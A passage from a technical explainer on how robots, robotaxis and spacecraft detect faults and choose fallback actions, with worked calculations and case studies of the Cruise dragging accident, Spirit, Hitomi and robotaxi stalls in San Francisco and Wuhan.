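A shorter persistence time reduces the pull but causes more false alarms. If the monitor checks the speed 20 times a second and random measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the errors alone exceed the threshold in about 4.6% of checks. If the monitor raises an alarm only after *n* checks in a row exceed the threshold, these errors cause roughly 72,000 × 0.0455ⁿ false alarms an hour. In this example, the robot also crosses ten lift sills an hour, each of which slows it enough to exceed the threshold for 0.4 seconds.

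| Persistence time | False alarms from noise | False alarms from sills | Pull on the drip tube before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | about 3,300 an hour | 10 an hour | 2.5 cm |
| 0.15 s | about 7 an hour | 10 an hour | 7.5 cm |
| 0.3 s | one in 1,600 hours | 10 an hour | 15 cm |
| 0.5 s | practically none | none | 25 cm |
| 2 s | practically none | none | 1 m |

A half-second alarm is suitable only if the tube has enough slack. With only 15 cm, the designer needs a faster alarm and must handle the sills differently, perhaps by marking them on the robot's map and relaxing the test there. Relaxing the test makes the robot slower to detect a real jam in a lift doorway. Raising the threshold to 0.4 m/s would nearly eliminate the noise, but the robot would never detect the drip tube.

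### Motor current, contact sensors and progress timers

A speed test can also miss a problem because the controller compensates for it. When a wheel falls behind its commanded speed, the controller sends the motor more current. If the motor is strong enough, the robot returns to 0.8 m/s while still dragging the drip stand, and the residual disappears.

The extra load still appears in the motor current, which in a common electric motor is proportional to the torque. But a fixed current limit has to allow for everything the robot normally does. On a level floor, the 40 kg robot might need 8 newtons to keep rolling. A five-degree ramp adds 34 newtons, and accelerating at 0.5 m/s² adds another 20. A limit equivalent to 62 newtons lets the robot accelerate up the ramp, but it also lets the robot push against somebody's leg with 54 newtons, about the weight of a 5.5 kg object, when it is rolling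 steadily on a level floor. A better monitor calculates the expected current from a tilt sensor and the commanded acceleration, then applies a much lower threshold to the difference between the measured and expected current.

Robot arms can use the same method at every joint. The software subtracts the torque needed to hold and accelerate the arm from the total, and treats the remainder as a sign of contact. Dedicated sensors can detect a touch more directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes collision sensors that stop a robot immediately on contact and artificial skin that senses its surroundings. Such sensors work only where the manufacturer has fitted them, so a bumper across the front of a delivery robot will not detect a hand under its chassis.

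Navigation software often adds a progress timer, which might declare the robot stuck if it moves less than half a metre in ten seconds. This catches problems that can't be detected from any single motor, such as a robot shuffling back and forth in front of a closed door. However, the timer depends on the robot's estimated position. If the hospital robot takes its heading from the gyroscope and its distance from the average of its two wheel speeds, the slipping wheel adds 0.4 m/s of false progress. After ten seconds, the robot's position on its map has moved four metres although the robot has not moved along the corridor, so the timer does not trigger.

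When a progress timer triggers, many navigation programs start a recovery routine, such as backing up or turning on the spot. These movements are sensible in front of a closed door but dangerous if the robot is stuck because its wheel is on somebody's foot.

A legged robot can make a similar error about the ground. A humanoid's balance controller relies on the floor pushing back when a foot presses down. If technicians hang the robot from a hoist and leave the controller running, it may move a leg to correct a slight tilt, but the tilt remains because the foot has nothing to press against. A controller that strengthens its correction while the tilt persists may swing the legs harder and harder. Force sensors in the feet can detect the missing load, but both feet also leave the ground during a hop. A hop that raises the body by 5 cm lasts about 0.2 seconds, so half a second without load on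 either foot is good evidence that the robot is hanging or has fallen. The monitor should then switch off the balance controller.

### One signal, several causes

Combining signals narrows down the possible causes, as the following table shows for a wheeled machine.

| Wheel sensor | Motor current | Movement of the machine | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | High | None | Kerb, door frame or seized bearing; a foot or body against the wheel |
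| No rotation | Near zero | None | Failed motor, broken wire or blown fuse |
| No rotation | Normal | Normal | Failed wheel sensor |
| Fast rotation | Low | Little or none | Ice; a wheel lifted off the ground by a kerb or a body |
| Rotation at commanded speed | High | Slower than commanded | Soft ground; an object or a person dragging along |

Electrical faults are fairly easy to distinguish from other problems. Obstacles are harder to tell apart, because a person can produce the same readings as a kerb, ice or soft ground. Measuring the wheel more precisely does not help much, since a tyre spinning on clothing and one spinning on ice can have the same speed and current.

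Different causes call for conflicting responses. A machine on ice should reduce its torque and try again gently, while one at a kerb can usually reverse. A machine with a person under it should not drive in either direction, because reversing can run over them a second time. A machine that always responds to the most common cause will therefore respond correctly nearly every time, but may badly injure someone in the rare case when a person is under it.

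### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

In the Cruise accident in San Francisco, the car detected a collision and, later, a problem with its wheels, but misdiagnosed both. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the most favourable light.

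At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver later fled.

The robotaxi's software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths showed that they might collide. But the software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, so the robotaxi didn't slow down. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software stopped tracking her continuously and recognised her only intermittently.

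She fell into the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would just have avoided contact. The car did not send a braking command until about half a second later, when it had covered roughly 4.4 of the 6.5 metres. It was still travelling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) when it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, relates the braking delay to the industry's wider dispute over how many false alarms, or "phantom braking" events, to accept for a faster reaction.

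The car's collision monitor correctly detected the impact and estimated its location from the positions of objects that the software had been tracking just before. The car's own body hid all of the woman except one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the car had hit her with its front bumper and run over her.

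This error determined what the car did next. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there in a minimal risk condition after a side impact. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again about 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its digital map led the software to reject it as a place to stop.

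The car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged the woman trapped underneath it about 20 feet (6 metres). The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), but wheel slip ended it early. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control responded to a wheel that was spinning because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the other wheels to put the car into a degraded state, a restricted mode for faults in its own equipment. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, the software had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor.

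Koopman points out that this state called for a gradual stop, although Exponent describes the stop as immediate. The car took another three seconds to stop, and came to rest with a rear tyre on the woman's legs. It had dragged her for seven seconds, five of them after the first recorded wheel slip. The residual test did detect the abnormal wheel motion and stop the car, but the software did not connect the slip with the collision a few seconds earlier.

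The car's wide-angle left camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman suggests that its training data apparently contained no images of legs protruding from under a car.

People were slow to understand the accident too. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over, and one later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise's incident team first rated the accident a minor collision. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer reported in a chat channel with 77 employees that data from the remote session showed the car moving again after it had stopped. Senior managers discussed the dragging from about 6 a.m. Cruise then failed to point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators, and on 24 October California's Department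 of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### What would have prevented the dragging

Exponent identifies the root cause of the second movement as the software mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact. If the software had recognised the frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor, because the car's position otherwise met the requirement for stopping in the outermost lane. Koopman accepts that the map contributed, but argues that such errors are inevitable and that a car must be safe despite them.

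The two analyses differ on the software losing track of the woman, but their findings are compatible. Koopman considers it a central failure that the software in effect stopped accounting for a pedestrian it had just detected a few feet away. Exponent concludes that the intermittent *classification* did not contribute to the pull-over, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian anyway. Cruise had made a cautious assumption about what the car had hit, but not about where that person might be. Even perfect classification would not have helped if the software had still placed the woman beside the car.

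Koopman's other proposals would have interrupted the sequence of events at different points. A program trained to recognise legs in the side camera could have kept the car still, and one that kept a record of people after losing track of them could have blocked the pull-over. A safety driver on board would probably have shut down the automation. The simplest change would have been to wait for remote confirmation before moving after any crash that might involve a pedestrian. It is also the most robust, because it doesn't require the car to detect the person. This woman's legs were visible from the side, but someone entirely under the floor might not appear in any camera.

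In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the collision software. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety agency's investigation, quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the update "would have remained stationary" in the October accident. The document does not describe a test of that claim. When the investigation closed, Cruise had gone out of business and none of its automated driving software was still in use on public roads.

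### When the diagnosis is uncertain

After any unexplained contact, a machine should act as if it may be holding a person until somebody or something has ruled that out. Koopman's rule for self-driving cars is that, before any movement, the position of every vulnerable road user, "including potentially under the AV", should be unambiguous. Ruling a person out takes positive evidence, such as a clear view of the space around and beneath the machine. The software's failure to detect anyone is not enough if the sensors do not cover that space.

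The rule can be justified even when a person is unlikely to be there. If *p* is the probability that someone is entrapped, *H* the harm from moving in that case and *C* the cost of waiting, then waiting is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Koopman cites a reported settlement of between $8 million and $12 million for the woman in San Francisco. A settlement is a crude measure of an injury, and this one covers the first impact as well as the dragging. If *H* is $8 million, and a blocked lane and a staff visit together cost $800, the car should wait when the chance that a person is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher just after a collision with an unidentified object.

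Cars would lose little operating time if the rule applied only after collisions, because collisions are rare. The data Cruise supplied to NHTSA include 34 crashes or fires, and NHTSA counted five collisions with pedestrians in total. If the cars had stood still for half an hour after each of the 34 incidents, they would have lost 17 hours.

Wheel slip is much more common, and a car that waited for an inspection after every slip would be unusable in frosty weather. A workable compromise is to treat slip as possible contact with a person only when there is another warning sign, such as a recent impact, a sudden extra load or a nearby pedestrian the car can no longer track. The Cruise car had recorded an impact and lost track of a pedestrian within the previous six seconds.

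Small robots touch things more often. Suppose each of a hospital's 20 delivery robots has two unexplained contacts a day. If a member of staff has to spend six minutes walking to each one, the 40 stops take four hours of staff time a day. If a remote operator first spends a minute checking the cameras for each stop and can rule out a person in 36 of them, staff only have to visit the other four, and the total falls to 64 minutes. Nearly all of these stops will prove needless, so the time the rule takes depends mainly on how quickly someone can check.

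Waiting can also endanger people. When a vehicle is stuck on a rail crossing, *C* includes the risk to everyone on an approaching train, and there may be only a minute to look under the vehicle. The machine then depends on a remote operator who answers at once, or on a bystander who can see things its sensors can't detect.

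## Lost contact, and many machines stopping at once

A remote operator may be unable to help a machine because the link to it has failed or because too many other machines need help at the same time. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how long the machine may wait for the operator and what it does after that.

### Heartbeats and permissions that expire

Messages stop arriving when a radio link fails, but also when the operator has nothing to send. To distinguish the two, the control station sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. A timer in the machine, called a watchdog, restarts with each heartbeat and triggers a defined reaction if the next one does not arrive in time. Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell uses a watchdog of this kind with a 192-millisecond limit.

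Suppose the hospital robot receives ten heartbeats a second, and its watchdog stops it after three are missing. At 0.8 m/s it travels 24 cm in that time. If the radio loses 1% of messages at random, it will lose three in a row about once in 28 hours, so one robot in a fleet of 20 will stop needlessly about every 1.4 hours. If the watchdog allows five missing heartbeats, the robot travels 40 cm, but random losses will stop it only about once in 32 years. Real losses, however, come in bursts. A steel lift may block the signal for 20 seconds, which would stop the robot on every ride at either setting.

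A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. The control station may go on sending heartbeats after the operator has left the desk or the camera picture has frozen. A permission that expires solves this problem. For example, the operator allows the robot to drive to a particular ward until 14:32:10, and the robot stops then unless the operator renews the permission. Railways have long used a mechanical version, a pedal or handle that the driver must keep pressing.

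Renewal must require the operator's attention. If a background program renews the permission automatically, the renewal is just another heartbeat signal and doesn't show that the operator is paying attention. The permission's duration also matters, because at 0.8 m/s a 60-second permission lets the robot travel up to 48 metres after the operator has lost sight of it.

### Mines that must become harmless

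The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 applied the same idea to weapons. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss their target. An anchored mine can meet this rule mechanically if the pull of the cable holds its firing circuit closed and a spring opens the circuit when the cable breaks. States that did not yet own mines that met these rules only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, which left a large gap in the convention.

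The rules for landmines are more exact. Under a 1996 amendment to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of at most 10%. They must also have a backup, called self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs down irreversibly. After 120 days, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup therefore has to disable at least 99% of those. A battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the electronics have failed.

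Self-deactivation does not remove the explosive, so clearance teams still have to treat each mine as live. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines for its members, including self-deactivating ones.

### Hold, return, land or shut down

When a robot loses contact with its operator, every common reaction is wrong in some situations, whereas a mine is always safer when inactive.

| Reaction | Where it suits | When it is wrong |
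|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Delivery robot in a wide corridor | The machine blocks a track, a traffic lane or a fire door, or runs down its battery while waiting |
| Return to the starting point | Drone over open fields | The position estimate is wrong, an obstacle blocks the route, or the starting point has moved, as on a ship |
| Land | Drone with a low battery | Water, a crowd or a road lies below |
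| Shut down | Robot with spring-applied brakes | The machine needs power to balance, hold a load or receive its next command |

Designers often combine these reactions in a sequence. A drone may hold for a while in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land wherever it is if the battery runs low. The longest it can hold is

*t*_hold = *t*_left − *t*_return − *t*_reserve

If the drone has 20 minutes of flight left, needs eight to return and keeps four in reserve, it can hold for eight minutes. If a headwind doubles the return time, the drone has to leave at once. A fixed five-minute hold would be safe in the first case but would use up the reserve in the second.

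A robot's response to a lost link must never override a latched protective stop. If a robot has stopped after unexplained physical contact and its radio then fails, returning to base could drag a person along.

### Commands that arrive too late

A robot can also be dangerous when its connection returns, because it may carry out old commands. Suppose the hospital robot enters a lift and loses its connection. The operator sends "forward two metres", sees no movement, and sends it twice more. The network stores all three commands and delivers them when the doors open. The robot then drives six metres into a corridor that the operator has not seen for half a minute.

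To prevent this, the control station can give each command a time stamp *t*_sent, a lifetime *L* and a sequence number. The robot carries out the command only if

*t*_now − *t*_sent ≤ *L*

and the sequence number is higher than that of the last command it accepted. With a lifetime of half a second, all three commands expire in the lift. The sequence number rejects duplicates and commands that arrive in the wrong order.

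Time stamps work only if the clocks agree. If the robot's clock is three seconds slow, a command that is 3.4 seconds old appears to be 0.4 seconds old, and the robot accepts it. A designer can avoid comparing clocks by having the robot send a new random number with each status message. The operator's command must include the latest number, and the robot uses its own clock to measure how long ago it sent that number. After an outage, the robot discards all earlier numbers, so it rejects any command sent before the outage.

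Even a fresh command can be out of date if somebody has just stepped in front of the robot, so the robot still has to check its path. It also helps to command a destination instead of a distance, because a robot that receives "drive to the nurses' station" three times ends up in the same place as if it had received it once. But the robot should accept a stop command however old it is, because obeying an old stop usually causes only a needless interruption, while ignoring one may injure somebody.

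### Spirit: a watchdog that kept restarting the fault

Spacecraft are out of contact much of the time, so they rely heavily on automatic reactions. NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and stopped sending usable data on 21 January. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson trace the failure to a fault in the software that managed the rover's files. Both worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission.

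At every start-up, this software built an index of the files in the rover's flash memory. The index kept space for deleted files, so it never shrank. A wrong setting let the index take all the free working memory. If a program then tried to create a file, a second wrong setting made the program freeze silently instead of receiving an error message.

A health monitor restarted the computer whenever it found a frozen program. Restarting clears many software faults, but not this one, which lay in the stored files. Each start-up rebuilt the oversized index, the next attempt to create a file froze, and the monitor forced another restart. The rover also alternated between copies of its software, which protects against a damaged copy, but this did not help because every copy read the same files.

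The designers had allowed time for people to step in. When the error recurred during start-up, the software waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, resulting in about 48 restarts a day. Some restarts cut off the rover's transmissions, and others garbled incoming commands.

The team at first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. They asked the rover for "beeps", short radio signals without data, and received some. This proved that the rover could receive and carry out commands, but the beeps, like any heartbeat signal, did not show whether the rest of the software was working.

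Meanwhile, the rover could not shut down for the night. The frozen program held a lock on the file system, and the shutdown procedure waited for that lock without a time limit. The electronics stayed on overnight and drained the batteries. When the software detected the low charge, it started the same shutdown procedure, which failed again. On the third night, protective hardware in the battery charger disconnected the batteries. This worked because the hardware did not depend on the file system or the flight computer.

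The rescue also bypassed the faulty software. For more than two and a half hours, the team repeatedly sent a command that the rover's hardware could process by itself. The command set a marker that made the software start without the flash memory, in what the engineers called crippled mode. The marker disappeared when the power went off, so they had to resend the command every morning. They later erased the flash memory and rebuilt the file system, and Spirit resumed normal science on its 33rd Martian day.

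Two changes might have prevented most of the trouble. The hardware could have cut the power when shutdown exceeded a time limit, even at the risk of damaging files. The software could also have entered crippled mode by itself after several failed restarts. It already counted them, but used the count only to set the delay and choose a software copy.

### Hitomi: automatic reactions to a false reading

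Automatic reactions, which had wasted Spirit's energy, destroyed the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, covers about seven hours on 26 March 2016. Parts of it rest on simulation because the satellite was often out of contact.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, whose small errors add up over time. A star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, corrected these errors. After a planned turn early that morning, the software began recalculating the gyroscope error. The settings allowed large corrections at first so that observations could resume quickly. Within minutes the star tracker stopped supplying corrections, leaving the estimated error stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software calculated that the motionless satellite was turning and used a spinning wheel inside it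 to counter the supposed rotation, which made the satellite start turning.

When the star tracker recovered, its readings were right, but the software rejected any that differed by more than one degree from its own estimate of the satellite's orientation. The error in that estimate was growing by 21.7 degrees per hour, so it passed one degree in less than three minutes. JAXA had chosen this rule because star trackers occasionally give false readings and because staff on the ground could deal with a lasting disagreement. The software did not use the Sun sensor to check the orientation, although the solar panels were turning away from the Sun.

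The wheels now had to store more and more momentum. Magnetic coils should have reduced it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they relied on the same false orientation. JAXA's last data show the wheels at 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. According to the simulations, the satellite passed the limit shortly afterwards and switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. The thrusters had the wrong control settings and made the satellite spin faster. Both solar panels probably broke off at their bases. JAXA calculated that this would happen at about 150 degrees per second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds.

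Hitomi passed over ground stations three times during these hours, for a total of 38 minutes. The data from every pass show an abnormal orientation, but nobody halted the sequence in time, and Hitomi's wheel kept gathering momentum. A design that relies on people on the ground to resolve disagreements between sensors needs to keep the machine safe until they respond.

A robot should also check whether its automatic response to a fault is working. If a satellite fires its thrusters to slow a spin and the spin gets faster, it should stop firing. Had Hitomi done this, it would still have been spinning with little power, but it might have stayed in one piece long enough for engineers to find the wrong settings.

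### The San Francisco blackout

Many machines asking for help at once can also overwhelm their operators, even when every communication link works. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in traffic. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

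Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative called such details trade secrets at a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January. The figure emerged at a city hearing on 2 March. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, and a spokesperson said that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout area, which makes about two stoppages per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to confuse stoppages with cars.

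KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counted stoppages of two minutes or more, and some lasted much longer. SFCTA records that Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. An emergency line therefore needs its own staff, who stay on it even when the cars need help.

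The surge explains why a queue formed, but perhaps not why it became so bad. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests may cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. He makes clear that both ideas are speculation. He also notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

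### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

At least 100 robotaxis operated by the internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police attributed this to a "system failure" without explaining it, and the investigation was still under way the next day, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A shared cause, such as faulty software or a failed central service, is far more likely than 100 separate failures. If each of 500 cars breaks down once in 500 hours on average, there is about one breakdown an hour, and 100 separate breakdowns within an hour would almost never happen.

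Accounts differ on whether passengers could get out. Police said they left the cars safely, while local media reported that some remained shut inside for nearly two hours. Both accounts can be true, since a police officer said that the doors opened but some passengers hesitated because of the traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. In another car, a screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger climbed out.

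On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures around the fireworks near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge held Waymo's electric cars in traffic for so long that several ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at around a dozen, but KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 stuck in a single parking area, so the lower figure may cover only part of the disruption.

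Stopped cars also held up working ones. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo with a line of other robotaxis waiting behind it, though they could have driven around it. Ordinary traffic queued back into the Presidio, a large park. Human drivers slowly realised that the robotaxis would not move and overtook them one by one.

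A car can avoid running flat if its software reserves enough energy both for the wait and for the drive to a parking place:

*E* = *P* × *t* + *e* × *d*

*P* is the power the car uses while standing, *t* is the expected wait, *e* is the energy it needs per kilometre and *d* is the distance to the parking place. Suppose a standing car uses 3 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and needs 0.25 kWh per kilometre to drive. It must reserve 8 kWh for a two-hour wait and an 8 km drive. An empty car that switches off its air conditioning and some of its computers might use only 1 kW while standing, so it could wait six hours on the same reserve.

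### What regulators can require

California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that requires robotaxi companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reported in March. That would have dealt with the 53-minute call, but the rule doesn't cover requests from cars. After the blackout, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was also drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail.

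In the same article, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for extra permit conditions once a fleet exceeds a certain size. This makes sense because the danger grows faster than the fleet. Ten stopped cars inconvenience a few streets, while a thousand can block the tow trucks that would remove them. San Francisco has little authority over the companies, and after the July gridlock its mayor asked the state to make them prove before deployment that their cars can cope with large events.

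Smith wants a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. The UN rules on driverless vehicles do not set one either. He argues that a car may not deserve its level 4 classification if it merely pauses in a traffic lane until a human answers.

### How a queue for remote help grows

Suppose a company has *N* = 40 operators, and each needs *s* = 0.5 minutes to answer a request. Together they can answer

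*c* = *N* / *s* = 80 requests a minute

During a blackout, the cars send λ = 200 requests a minute for *T* = 30 minutes. The backlog at the end is

*Q* = (λ − *c*) × *T* = (200 − 80) × 30 = 3,600 requests

A car that sends its request at that moment waits

*W* = *Q* / *c* = 3,600 / 80 = 45 minutes

If requests fall to 20 a minute after the surge, operators can reduce the backlog by 60 a minute, so they need another hour to clear it. If the unusual conditions raise the time per answer from 30 to 45 seconds, the longest wait increases to more than 82 minutes.

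A company can shorten the wait by adding operators or by letting the cars resolve more situations themselves. The table compares the two.

| Longest wait | Operators needed if cars send all 200 requests a minute | Requests that cars must resolve themselves if there are 40 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 40 | none |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 33% |
| 7.5 minutes | 80 | 50% |
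| No growing queue | 100 | 60% |

Staffing for the peak is expensive because ten operators could handle a normal day's 20 requests a minute. Halving the requests shortens the longest wait by five-sixths without adding operators. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would make fewer requests when crossing dark intersections. It also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

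The model assumes an unlimited supply of cars, but a car waiting at one dark signal cannot send a request from the next. If 800 cars each had one open request, 40 operators would clear them in ten minutes. Waymo employed about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. The company has not disclosed how long the cars waited or how many operators were on duty, so outsiders cannot tell whether the blackout delays came from too few people, slow answers or poor handling of the queue.

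Duplicate requests can make a queue grow faster than operators can clear it. If 3,600 waiting cars repeat their request every five minutes and the software treats each copy as new, they add 720 requests a minute, nine times what the operators can handle. The software should allow only one open request per car and update it as the situation changes.

### Local fallback and a staggered return

Requests for help should expire, as commands do. An answer that arrives after 45 minutes may be out of date, for example because a police officer is now directing traffic at the intersection. Each car therefore needs a waiting limit and a fallback it can carry out without help. At a dark signal, it might wait two minutes, then cross as at a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear path, or pull over to the kerb if they don't. Its request can then be removed from the queue.

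Some requests must not expire in this way. A car that may have a person underneath has to stay still until somebody has checked, however long that takes, so its request belongs at the front of the queue. Cars that block a railway track or an ambulance should come next, followed by those that block other robotaxis. If ten cars stand in line and only the first has a problem, one 30-second answer can free them all. Serving requests strictly in order of arrival may leave the car with the problem until last. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since introduced a triage system.

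If the queue keeps growing, the company can stop sending cars into the area. The sooner it does, the fewer cars it will have to clear. On the night of the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. It had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

Restarting the machines can create a second surge of requests. Suppose 800 parked cars restart within five minutes and each sends one request. The operators then receive 160 requests a minute, twice what they can handle, so the last cars wait five minutes for an answer, possibly in a traffic lane. If the company releases only 60 cars a minute, the release takes about 13 minutes, but the operators keep up and can still handle 20 other requests a minute. Machines that reconnect by themselves after a network failure can also spread the load if each waits a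 random time before contacting the control centre.

When the cause is uncertain, as on the first evening in Wuhan, the first group to restart should be much smaller. If ten cars restart and the shared fault remains, only ten stop on the road instead of several hundred. A car with a drained battery will not respond to any of these commands, so somebody has to go out and move it.

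## Freeing a trapped machine

A trapped machine that still has power pushes or pulls against whatever holds it, but stays still because the obstacle resists with equal force. When a rescuer removes the obstacle, the machine may leap forward while the rescuer's hands are still close by. The force can come from the motors, from energy stored elsewhere in the machine, or from both. Switching off the power stops the motors but does not release the stored energy.

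### Energy that remains after the power goes off

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for the agency's inspectors, names springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders as robot parts that can hold hazardous energy. Raised loads also store energy, as does anything the robot has bent while pushing against an obstacle. The table gives invented but realistic examples.

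| Where the energy is | Example | Amount | How to make it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent part | Arm pulls a bracket 5 cm out of shape with 2,000 N | 50 joules | Take the strain with a hoist or clamp and let it off slowly |
| Raised load | 100 kg part held 1.5 m above the floor | 1,470 joules | Lower it or prop it up |
| Compressed air | 50 mm piston at 6 bar | Push of nearly 1,200 N | Support anything the air holds up, then open a vent |
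| Capacitor in a motor drive | 1,000 microfarads at 560 volts | 157 joules | Wait, then measure the voltage |

If the arm in the first row hooks its gripper behind the bracket and somebody presses the emergency stop, the spring-applied brakes hold the arm in its strained position, so the bracket stays bent. A technician who then saws through the bracket or opens the brakes releases the 50 joules all at once, enough to throw a 10 kg gripper at about 3 m/s.

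Compressed air can stay under pressure much longer. OSHA gives 80 to 90 psi, about 6 bar, as the typical pressure for grippers and other tools on the end of an arm. Closing the supply valve may trap this air in the cylinder, so a jammed piston can shoot to the end of its stroke when somebody frees it the next morning. Venting creates another hazard if the pressure is holding something up. OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line leaks, and the same can happen when a technician opens the line on purpose.

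A capacitor mainly threatens rescuers with an electric shock. Drives usually contain a resistor that discharges it, and the voltage falls as

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × e^(−*t* / *RC*)

With a resistor *R* of 100,000 ohms and the capacitor *C* in the table, the voltage takes about four minutes to fall from 560 to 50 volts. If the resistor has burnt out, the voltage hardly falls, so a technician has to measure it.

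The U.S. Department of Energy's *OSH Technical Reference* (1993) calls for every robot system to have a means of controlling the release of stored energy and a way to shut off the power from outside the robot's reach. A vent valve or brake release defeats the purpose of both rules if a technician can reach it only by leaning under the arm.

### How a blocked controller builds up force

Motors add to the danger because their control software often pushes harder the longer the machine is stuck. A common speed controller calculates the force *F* from the difference between the target speed and the actual speed *v*:

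*F* = *K*p × (*v*target − *v*) + *K*i × ∫ (*v*target − *v*) d*t*

The proportional term depends on the present difference. The integral term adds up the difference over time, which lets the robot overcome a steady resistance such as a ramp. A door frame also resists steadily, but the robot can't overcome it by pushing harder.

Suppose the 40 kg hospital robot is passing through a doorway with a target speed of 0.5 m/s when it wedges against the frame. *K*p is 100 N per m/s, *K*i is 50 N per m, and the motors can push with at most 200 N. While the robot stands still, the proportional term stays at 50 N and the integral term grows by 25 N every second. After six seconds the total reaches the motors' limit. The motors can't push any harder, but the integral term keeps growing and reaches 250 N after ten seconds. Engineers call this integral windup.

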